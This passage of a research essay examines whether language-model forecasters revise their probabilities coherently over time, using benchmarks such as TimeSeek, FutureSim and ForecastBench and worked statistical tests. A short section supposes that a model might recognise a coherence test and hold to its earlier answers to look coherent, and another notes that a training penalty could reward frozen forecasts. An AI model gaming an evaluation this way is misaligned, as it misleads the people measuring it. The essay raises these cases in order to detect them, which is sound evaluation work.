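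| GPT-5.2 without search | +0.125 | −0.203 | −0.474 | −0.682 | −1.853 |

With search, four of the ten models beat the market at the first checkpoint and none did at the last. The scores in the top row can fall because the market improves, even if the forecaster gets no worse. For example, a forecaster that answered 0.27 on every date, the share of these markets that resolved YES, would always have a Brier score of 0.197. If the market's Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.05, that forecaster's skill would drop from about +0.01 to −2.9 even though its forecasts stayed the same.

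The rows without search come close to this case. Without tools, a model gets the same question at every checkpoint with only the date changed, so its accuracy shouldn't change much. If it doesn't change at all, the fall in Claude's skill from −0.022 to −2.212 means that the market's Brier score shrank to about a third of its starting value. The same calculation for the other nine models shows the market improving by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4. On the same assumption, Claude's Brier score with search improved by about 30% between the first checkpoint and the last, much less than the market's.

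A forecaster can lag the market without drifting, because the martingale property concerns what the forecaster knows, and traders may know more. In an example from FutureSim given by Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5's forecasts for Nepal's next prime minister moved in the same direction as Polymarket's but slightly later, which they attribute to an archive without social media posts. A trader could have predicted the model's next revision, but only by using information missing from that archive.

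Some of the lag could still hide a coherence problem. Lee and colleagues found that the models did worst where the market was nearly certain. Claude's skill was −0.692 when the price was within 0.10 of 0 or 1, compared with +0.301 when it was within 0.10 of 0.50. Suppose Claude answers 0.15 on questions where the market price is 0.03, and 3% of them resolve YES. The average change from Claude's forecast to the outcome is then −0.12. But if 15% of all the questions where Claude answers 0.15 resolve YES, its forecasts are calibrated and it merely can't tell the safe cases from the others. Grouping the results by the model's forecast instead of by the price would show whether the forecasts are calibrated.

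The early lead over the market is also uncertain, because the models may have been trained on data from after their early forecasts. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest knowledge cutoff any of the models' makers had stated. This keeps the outcomes out of the training data, but not events that followed the early checkpoints. A market of the median length, 89 days, that closed on 15 November would have opened on 18 August and reached its halfway checkpoint at the start of October. A model trained on data up to October could have known about events after each of its first three forecasts. The problem is worse for the longest market, which ran for 337 days.

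GPT-5.2 beat the first-day price by 0.125 without search, which is a possible sign of this. Sensible base rates might have been enough, since the first prices on a small market can be poor and half of these markets never traded more than about $35,000. The model's training data might also have included what happened next. Splitting the early checkpoints into those before and after each model's cutoff would help separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and differences of this size on 150 markets may be partly chance.

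Prophet Arena shows a similar pattern on more events but with older models. For an event that closes in sixteen days, it schedules forecasts sixteen, eight, four and two days before the close, and so on down to a minimum gap. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, too close to show which was better. The best models were ahead of the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached.

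Every prompt in Prophet Arena included the latest market prices at the time of the forecast, whereas models in TimeSeek couldn't see the price. Regressing a model's next revision on the gap between the price and its current forecast would therefore be a fair test of coherence in Prophet Arena, but not in TimeSeek.

The curve of accuracy by time to resolution doesn't show how individual forecasts changed. An event that entered the benchmark two days before it resolved appears only at the short end of the curve, so the two ends cover partly different events. Sport also makes up 76% of the total, and football matches generate a lot of late news about injuries and line-ups. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* leaves forecasts from the last three hours out of its main results, on the grounds that they mostly measure access to live information.

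### What TruthTensor calls drift

TruthTensor (Shahabi and colleagues) centres its evaluation on three kinds of drift. Narrative drift is inconsistency in the model's reasoning about an event from one date to the next. Confidence drift is a mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, usually called miscalibration. Temporal drift compares the model's latest change with the market's. It is the closest of the three to a coherence test, although TruthTensor doesn't use "drift" to mean predictable revisions.

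The paper gives two formulas for temporal drift, and lower is better in both. The formula in the instructions to the agents subtracts the size of the market's change from the size of the model's change. The formula in an appendix multiplies the two sizes.

| Model's change | Market's change | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
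| +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |

The difference formula gives the best score to a model that does not respond to the news. The product formula scores a model that changes its forecast by 0.30 for no reason as well as one that leaves its forecast unchanged, and it penalizes a model for following the market exactly. Neither formula distinguishes a change in the right direction from one in the wrong direction. Even a corrected version would measure agreement with the market, and a coherent forecaster with different information might disagree with the market.

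The test also influences what it measures. The prompt includes the drift formula and an instruction to keep drift low. One of the four strategies it offers agents is to smooth their probability changes, but smoothing a justified change produces the slow, predictable revisions that a drift test should detect. The agents also see their past trades and the current prices, and they adopt a user-specified personality.

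Shahabi and colleagues report more than 1.18 million probability updates from eight models over 30 days, from 12 December 2025 to 10 January 2026. They describe which models changed their estimates most and say that longer answers went with larger swings, but they give no drift scores or figures for the size of the swings. The prompt they print requests trades, amounts and reasons, with no separate field for a probability.

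The only table of results reports profit and loss. All eight models lost money, from about $37 per agent for Kimi K2 Thinking to about $195 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, out of a starting balance of $6,000. These losses are very weak evidence about coherence because they depend on bet sizes and on rules such as a compulsory sale after a 5% loss.

### Growing confidence without news

FutureSim offers better evidence of drift, although it wasn't designed to measure it. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025, and its questions resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. Agents begin with about 7.1 million articles and receive another 244,000 as the days pass. They also learn the answers to resolved questions and their own scores.

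In one experiment, Goel and colleagues stopped adding articles after the first day. GPT-5.5's final accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. More importantly for coherence, the agent kept revising its forecasts and became steadily more confident. Its skill score eventually fell below zero, which in FutureSim, unlike in TimeSeek, is the score for giving no forecast at all.

A coherent forecaster has no reason to become more confident, on average, without new information. This rise in confidence resembles the hardening of beliefs that He and colleagues found within single stretches of reasoning, but it occurred across simulated days.

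Innocent explanations could account for part of the rise in confidence. The agent could keep searching the old articles and might have found useful evidence it had missed, as a forecaster does within a single research run. The daily results also gave it some new information, at least about its own record. But useful evidence should have improved the skill score, and the score got worse. The experiment covers only one model, and Goel and colleagues don't report the average rise in confidence or how much it varied between questions.

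### Starting from a poor forecast

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues started all five agents from the first-day forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved at all. None reached a skill score of zero by the end of March, even though the agents received their negative scores as questions resolved and some had achieved positive scores when starting from their own forecasts.

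A coherent forecaster that takes over someone else's forecasts should, on the first day, replace any it disagrees with. After that, it should revise its forecasts only in response to news. An agent that moves slowly from an inherited forecast towards its own view makes predictable revisions, and one that never fully adopts that view keeps probabilities it wouldn't have given if asked afresh.

However, the instructions may have caused much of this. The experiment used the researchers' own version of the agent software, whose prompt tells agents not to forecast a question again from scratch without specific new evidence, and to skip questions where they find none. An agent that follows these rules will keep a bad forecast until it finds an article that justifies a change. All five agents revised their forecasts at least once on only 46 of the 330 questions, and scores on those 46 rose quickly.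 Goel and colleagues suggest that those questions probably had strong new evidence.

Running the experiment without those rules would show how much of the anchoring comes from the models. The existing runs would also support a sharper test, which is to regress the agent's later revisions on the difference between two forecasts for each question: its own first-day forecast in the main experiment minus the forecast it inherited. A positive slope would mean that the agent was still moving towards a view it could have stated at the beginning.

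The comparison between updating forecasts daily and asking each question separately raises a similar problem. GPT-5.5 reached 24.8% accuracy when it updated its forecasts through the simulation, and 31.2% when Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately, one day before the question resolved. They take the gap as a sign that the agent adapts inefficiently.

On 330 questions, the gap amounts to about 21 more correct answers. But the agent that started afresh could work on one question at a time, while the agent in the simulation had to choose each day which of several hundred questions to search for. Its last forecast on some of them may have been weeks old. A fairer comparison would make the simulation agent reconsider every question the day before it resolves, with its old forecast and notes in view. Any remaining gap would then come from the material it had carried forward.

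The gap also disappears in the skill score, which takes probabilities into account. The fresh forecasts had more correct top answers but scored no better, because the model spread its probabilities poorly over the possible answers. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so it can change when a probability moves from 0.35 to 0.45 but stay the same when one moves from 0.50 to 0.95. The skill score is a much better guide to revisions, and it shows no clear disadvantage to updating day by day.

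### Memory and the company of other agents

For all three models that Goel and colleagues tested, agents did better when they could write notes for later days. The notes prevented some overreaction to weak search results, but they also made models overconfident, because the models treated reasons and lessons they had written earlier as established facts. Memory may therefore reduce jumps between dates while adding to slow drift. An accuracy score combines the two effects, so separate figures for movement and mean revision would be more useful.

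How far copies of DeepSeek V3.2 diverge also depends on what they can see. In a further experiment, three copies ran together, and each could see the average of their current forecasts. Their forecasts moved closer together, although the scoring rewarded forecasts that added something to the average.

This could produce drift even if each copy does well on its own. An agent that moves a little closer to the average every day is making predictable revisions, because a coherent agent would decide at once how much weight to give the other opinions and adjust once. The same applies to a forecaster that sees a market price or a crowd forecast on every query date. Goel and colleagues measured how far apart the forecasts were, which can't distinguish a single adjustment from a gradual one.

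### The calculations still to do

The papers on TimeSeek, TruthTensor and FutureSim report neither excess movement nor a regression of one revision on the last. For benchmarks that already publish Brier scores by date, one further number would be enough for a first check. Write "early" and "late" for two forecasts on the same question. Then

(outcome − early)² = (outcome − late)² + (late − early)² + 2 × (late − early) × (outcome − late).

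If the series has the martingale property with the outcome as its last value, the final term averages zero, so the improvement in the Brier score must equal the average squared change in the forecast. For example, if a model's Brier score improves from 0.15 at the first checkpoint to 0.11 at the last, its squared changes should average 0.04, equivalent to a typical change of 0.20. An average of 0.09 would mean that the forecasts moved more than the gain in accuracy justified, while 0.02 would mean that they moved too little for the information gained.

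TimeSeek is the best place to start. Five checkpoints and an outcome give five revisions per market, so a tester can compute excess movement for each of the 150 markets and average the results. Lee and colleagues' repository includes the markets, checkpoints and code, but not the models' forecasts, so the tester may have to run the models again. This matters little, because the original design has only one answer per checkpoint, which is too few for this test. With a noise standard deviation of 0.07, as in the AIA Forecaster, noise alone would add about 0.05 to each market's excess movement. The standard error for 150 markets is about 0.012 if the values vary as much as in the earlier examples, so a perfectly coherent model would fail by about four standard errors. Collecting a second answer per checkpoint would prevent this.

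Forecasts made without search work almost like a placebo, because the model receives no news between checkpoints. Any movement in them comes from sampling noise or the changed date. If they move nearly as much as forecasts made with search, most of the movement isn't caused by news. The comparison is imperfect because searching adds its own noise. The date also carries some information. For example, a model asked in December whether something will happen by January can infer that it probably hadn't happened when the question was written. The checkpoints are usable only if they are scheduled from the announced closing date.

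A tester could use ForecastBench's files for the narrower question of whether a model's revisions simply follow the market price. If some market questions recur, the tester can match them across rounds and regress the change in the model's forecast on the change in the price it saw. A slope near 1 with little scatter would mean that the model's revisions match the market's. Where the organisers also ran the model without the price, the tester can compare its revisions in those runs, but they would mostly be noise because the model had no news either.

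FutureSim allows open-ended answers, so an agent may name a candidate in February whom it hadn't listed in January. The tester shouldn't treat this as a rise from exactly zero, but can follow each answer from the day the agent first names it. Goel and colleagues ran each model three times in the main experiment. The tester can therefore take the weights from one run and the revisions from another, which removes noise that builds up in an agent's memory.

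The choice of questions is harder to correct. Goel and colleagues wrote the questions from news reports published after the events, then removed those that models could answer confidently from articles dated June 2025 or earlier. If they removed only questions that models answered correctly, the filter kept the cases where a confident early forecast was wrong, and even a perfect forecaster would look overconfident on the remaining questions. Leaving out the outcomes wouldn't fix this, because news published before a surprising result also points towards it.

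The run with frozen news largely avoids that problem. The agent receives no new articles, so its revisions can't track the events that led to the outcome, and it matters much less that the researchers already knew the outcomes when they chose the questions. A tester could take the answer that the agent ranked first on the opening day and average the change in its probability across all the questions, week by week, until each one resolves. For a coherent agent, that average should stay close to zero.

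## Questions that resolve years after training

The questions in TimeSeek and FutureSim all closed within a year, so a tester can check the forecasts against outcomes. Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 until then, and by that time the developer will probably have withdrawn the model that made it. A coherence test doesn't need outcomes, but a forecast for 2035 should hardly change in any one month, so the test has very little to measure.

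### The long-dated questions that exist

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had a language model write the questions in their 2028 set as of 1 October 2024. One asks whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. From 900 such questions they built 3,000 groups of related questions, 300 for each of their ten logical checks. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 37% of the paraphrase checks, 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks. The researchers call the set a working prototype. They ran the forecaster only once, so there are no revised forecasts to study, and as of October 2026 the deadline of 1 January 2028 is less than fifteen months away.

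*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each question built from a data series eight resolution dates, which fall 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after the forecast. For forecasts made in July 2024, the three-year questions resolve in July 2027 and the ten-year questions in July 2034.

A typical template asks whether a figure will rise above its current value, so a tester who wants a series of forecasts on the same question has to save the original wording and starting value and reuse them. Until a ForecastBench market question resolves, the benchmark scores forecasts against the previous day's crowd forecast. A model can therefore score well for years on a question about reaching Mars by 2030 just by agreeing with the crowd.

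### What a few months can reveal

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.28 chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity before 2036. In April an experiment fails and the forecast drops to 0.15. By June it is back at 0.28, although nothing else has happened. The forecaster may still pass the logical checks on each date, giving "no plant will sell electricity" the complementary probability and a paraphrase of the question the same answer. If the same drop and recovery occurs on many questions, the forecasts show that the forecaster overreacts to news, nine years before the outcomes are known. Slow updating would appear as a series of small falls after April, and hardening would appear as forecasts that move away from 0.5 in months without news.

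Forecasts made on the same day can also be used to predict a later revision. Suppose the forecaster gives the fusion plant a 0.05 chance before 2028 as well as the 0.28 chance before 2036. If no plant has sold electricity by the start of 2028, the second forecast should average (0.28 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.24. A forecaster that leaves its forecasts unchanged on many such questions isn't taking the passing time into account.

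### How little a ten-year forecast should move

A forecast of 0.28 has an uncertainty, p(1 − p), of about 0.20. If information arrives evenly over ten years, 90 days should remove 0.20 × 90/3,650, or about 0.005, of that uncertainty. Expected movement over those 90 days, measured as the sum of squared revisions, is therefore also about 0.005, equivalent to one revision of 0.07.

Sampling noise can easily cause more movement than news should. Suppose the tester asks every week, averages ten draws each time, and a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.05. Each average then has a noise variance of 0.00025. Thirteen weekly revisions add 13 × 2 × 0.00025 = 0.0065 to excess movement, X, which is more than the total movement that news should cause. A single revision over the same 90 days adds only 0.0005.

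Correcting for noise removes this bias, but X still varies between questions because each question gets different news. X multiplies each revision by 1 − 2p, which is about 0.45 here, so its standard deviation over 90 days is about 0.45 × 0.07, or 0.032. With 200 independent questions, the smallest excess that the test can reliably detect is about 0.006, which would require the forecaster to move more than twice as much as it should. An excess of 20%, like that of the human forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data, would be only 0.001.

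Longer observation helps. This table shows how many independent questions the tester needs to detect a 20% excess, before allowing for sampling noise.

| Time observed | Expected movement | 20% excess | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.005 | 0.001 | 7,800 |
| 1 year | 0.02 | 0.004 | 2,000 |
| 2 years | 0.04 | 0.008 | 1,000 |

Slow drift is just as hard to detect. With 200 questions, the test can reliably detect a mean revision only if it is at least about 0.015 a quarter, which would add up to 0.6 over ten years. A drift of 0.002 a quarter would shift a forecast by 0.08 over the decade, but detecting it within one quarter requires more than 10,000 questions.

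Information may also arrive unevenly. In the options data that Augenblick and colleagues studied, uncertainty fell very little each day until a few weeks before expiry. For a question about a share index in 2035, the first 90 days may therefore justify less movement than 0.005. For questions like the fusion one, if the event is equally likely at any time, almost all the expected movement comes from the roughly one question in 124 that resolves YES within 90 days. Among 200 such questions, there is a one in five chance that none does. Meeting Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb, a total movement of at least 3, would require about 600 ten-year questions over 90 days.

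Large swings are much easier to detect. A forecast that rises by 0.10 one month and falls back the next adds 0.02 to movement, four times the quarter's allowance. A test with two hundred independent questions would easily detect such swings if they happened on most of them.

### Spending the queries

The weekly schedule has fourteen query dates with ten draws each, or 140 answers per question. With the same number of answers, the tester could ask seven questions at the start and end of the 90 days, with ten draws each time. This adds less noise to each question, and using seven times as many independent questions cuts the standard error by a factor of about 2.6. Asking a single question on those two dates, with 70 draws each time, would help much less.

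Weekly queries can still show whether the forecaster reverses itself, but the results need to be corrected for sampling noise. News should move a ten-year forecast by about 0.02 in a typical week, and a ten-draw average has a noise standard deviation of 0.016. Without correction, regressing each revision on the previous one would give a slope of about −0.28 even for a coherent forecaster. It makes sense to save weekly queries for the weeks around announced events, such as a vote or a reactor test.

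Adding more questions helps only if they depend on different events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of someone in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025. So much depends on the presidential election that a model could top a benchmark by betting everything on one result. Questions about 2035 have the same weakness, since a single war or recession could change forecasts about trade, energy and defence all at once.

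If 1,000 questions fall into twenty groups of fifty, and X values within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the questions provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. Adding more questions to the same groups can never raise that figure above 67, so beyond a certain point the tester needs new subjects or more time.

### The same question for successive models

A commercial model may not stay available for two years, so a long series of forecasts may need more than one model. Whether the forecasts still count as one forecaster's depends on what changed besides the model.

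In the cleanest case, a developer trains one model on text up to 2025, then another by the same method on the same text plus that of 2026, and so on. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a series of fixed checkpoints from one family to test whether language models remember economic outcomes. If the checkpoints in such a series differ only in how much text they were trained on, each has all the information the previous one had, and we can treat their answers as those of one forecaster that keeps reading. Any other difference between training runs would add noise shared by every answer sampled from a model, so the tester would ideally have two runs for each cutoff date.

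Commercial models usually change in other ways too. If one model gives the fusion plant a probability of 0.28 and its successor gives 0.40, the successor's training data may have included encouraging news, or the developer may have trained the successor to hedge less.

Better training could change forecasts almost as much as news does. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on ForecastBench improved by about 0.016 a year. If a new model's forecasts are calibrated and use all the information in the old model's, that improvement equals the average squared difference between the two sets of forecasts, so they would typically differ by about 0.13. On ten-year questions, a year of news should produce squared changes totaling about 0.02, so a similar improvement there would make the effect of changing models almost as large. Some of the improvement probably comes from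 later training data, which makes the effects of better training and news even harder to separate.

To study how models respond to news, the tester can use the changeover procedure described earlier, in which both models answer from the same article file and the difference between their forecasts is left out of the series. The combined series then tests coherence on average across the models. The tester could instead get a series from a single forecaster by keeping a copy of an open-weight model and supplying it with news until 2035, but the results may interest few people by then because the model would be so old.

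Someone who always uses the newest model should also care about the jumps between models. If each generation gives lower probabilities than the last on hundreds of questions, the next will probably go lower still, and that person should lower the current model's answers accordingly. Evidence for such a pattern accumulates slowly, because one new training method can shift every answer at once. Five releases therefore provide only four observations, however many questions they answer.

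### Coherent and wrong

Forecasts can be coherent over time and still all be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a set of technologies a 0.80 probability of arriving by 2035, when the right figure is 0.30. If the forecaster corrects this error evenly over ten years as events unfold, its forecasts fall by about 0.012 a quarter. That is just below the smallest drift a tester can detect with 200 questions, and in practice errors in different directions would partly cancel. The tester therefore has to get evidence of accuracy from other questions.

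The constant forecaster is also harder to detect on ten-year questions, because even a good forecast would barely move for months. The tester has to find occasions when the forecast clearly should change.

### Training on the test

Training a model to score well on temporal coherence by penalising the square of X would reward it for keeping its forecasts unchanged on questions that resolve in 2035, because their outcomes are not yet available to include. In the example of the two coin tosses, a perfect forecaster's X is always 0.125 or −0.125, so its penalty is about 0.016 each time it learns the result of the first toss. A forecaster that stays at 0.25 has no penalty as long as the outcome is left out. Once the outcome is included, the constant forecaster's penalty averages 0.047, while the perfect forecaster's is still 0.016.

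Penalising the average X over many series would no longer discourage legitimate learning, but like the drift penalty in *From Drift to Coherence*, it would not reward learning either.

Results on same-day consistency show why accuracy has to be part of the training. Yuan and colleagues found that a language model with no special training could remove every consistency violation from a set of related forecasts, but made the Brier score 4% worse. They trained a model that improved both consistency and the Brier score, using three roughly equal terms: the Brier score, a penalty for inconsistency, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts.

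A temporal version could take its accuracy term from questions that resolve soon and its coherence term from questions that resolve years later. But the model can see each question's deadline, so it might learn to update its forecasts on news for questions that close next month and leave them unchanged for those that close in 2035.

It is safer to train on outcomes and keep the coherence test for evaluation. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. They report large improvements on same-day consistency checks for long-term predictions, although the reward did not include consistency. Whether such training also improves coherence over time has yet to be tested.

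### When a model recognises the test

A stateless query hides the model's earlier answers, but if the tester publishes them during a test that runs for several years, the search tool may find them and later models may train on them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues point out that accidental training on their 2028 questions wouldn't automatically invalidate the consistency scores, because the set contains no outcomes to memorise. A temporal test is more vulnerable, since a model can look coherent just by repeating its old forecasts. The tester should keep both the questions and the forecasts private until the series ends.

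A model that suspects a coherence test could also estimate its earlier answer and stay close to it, because the article file shows what anyone could have known in July. The tester can check for this by sending the same articles in two prompts, only one of which warns that the answer will be compared with earlier ones. Smaller revisions under the warning would suggest that the model adjusts its answers to look coherent. Finding no difference would not rule this out, because the model might have recognised the test in both prompts.

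### Pairing with questions that resolve soon

For each long-dated question, the tester can add a few related questions that resolve within a year. Their outcomes let the tester compute Brier scores on the same subject and check whether the forecaster tends to err in one direction.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a precedent with human forecasters. Its 169 participants forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, examines 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Their errors on AI are a reason to suspect similar errors in their longer-term AI forecasts.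 But because the two groups were about equally accurate, the short-term results don't help much in deciding which group to trust where their long-term forecasts disagree.

Short-dated questions can also reveal a forecaster that fails to update on new evidence. Suppose a reactor test next spring has a 0.40 chance of success, and the forecaster gives the 2036 event a probability of 0.34 if the test succeeds and 0.24 if it fails. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average 0.28, which matches its current forecast. After the test, the forecast should rise by about 0.06 if the test succeeded or fall by about 0.04 if it failed. A forecast that stays at 0.28 contradicts the forecaster's earlier answers.

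Over many such events, the tester can regress the actual revision on the revision implied by the conditional forecasts, and the slope should be 1. If the tester queries the model shortly before and after each event, about fifty independent events of this size are enough to detect a slope of 0.75, far fewer than the thousands of questions needed for X. Noise in the conditional forecasts pulls the slope below 1, so the tester needs to take extra draws or correct for it. The tester should also use separate draws of the starting forecast to calculate the two revisions, because shared noise would push the slope up.

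### How far short-horizon results carry over

Most evidence about language-model forecasters comes from questions that resolve quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the benchmark's resolved questions are skewed towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells competing forecasts, but ForecastBench's schedule supports this claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. A system joins that leaderboard once at least 225 of its questions from data series have resolved, typically about ten days after submission, when only its seven-day forecasts should have come due.

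Human forecasts provide some longer records. The pseudonymous writer niplav found almost no correlation between how long questions stayed open and how accurate the forecasts on them were (−0.01 on Metaculus and −0.05 on a smaller site, PredictionBook). But forecasts on any given question were generally more accurate closer to resolution, so the near-zero correlations may only reflect which questions people choose to ask about the distant future.

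The data also become sparse beyond five years. An analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities found many resolved questions with ranges that long on PredictionBook but few on Metaculus. PredictionBook's users judge their own questions and don't compete for prizes, so they may forecast less carefully.

Coherence may carry over from short questions to long ones even less well than accuracy does. Augenblick and colleagues found that both markets and individual people in an experiment overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. By their estimates from the experiment, evidence that should raise a forecast from 0.28 to 0.30 would raise it to 0.31, while evidence that should raise it to 0.80 would raise it only to about 0.68. Evidence on ten-year questions is mostly weak, while evidence on questions close to resolving is often strong. If language models share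 this pattern, a forecaster that underreacts on short questions could overreact on long ones.

Short-dated questions are a better guide to how a model handles long-dated ones when the tester matches the strength of the news as well as the subject. For example, the early, quiet months of a two-year question resemble a ten-year question more than the last week before a vote does.
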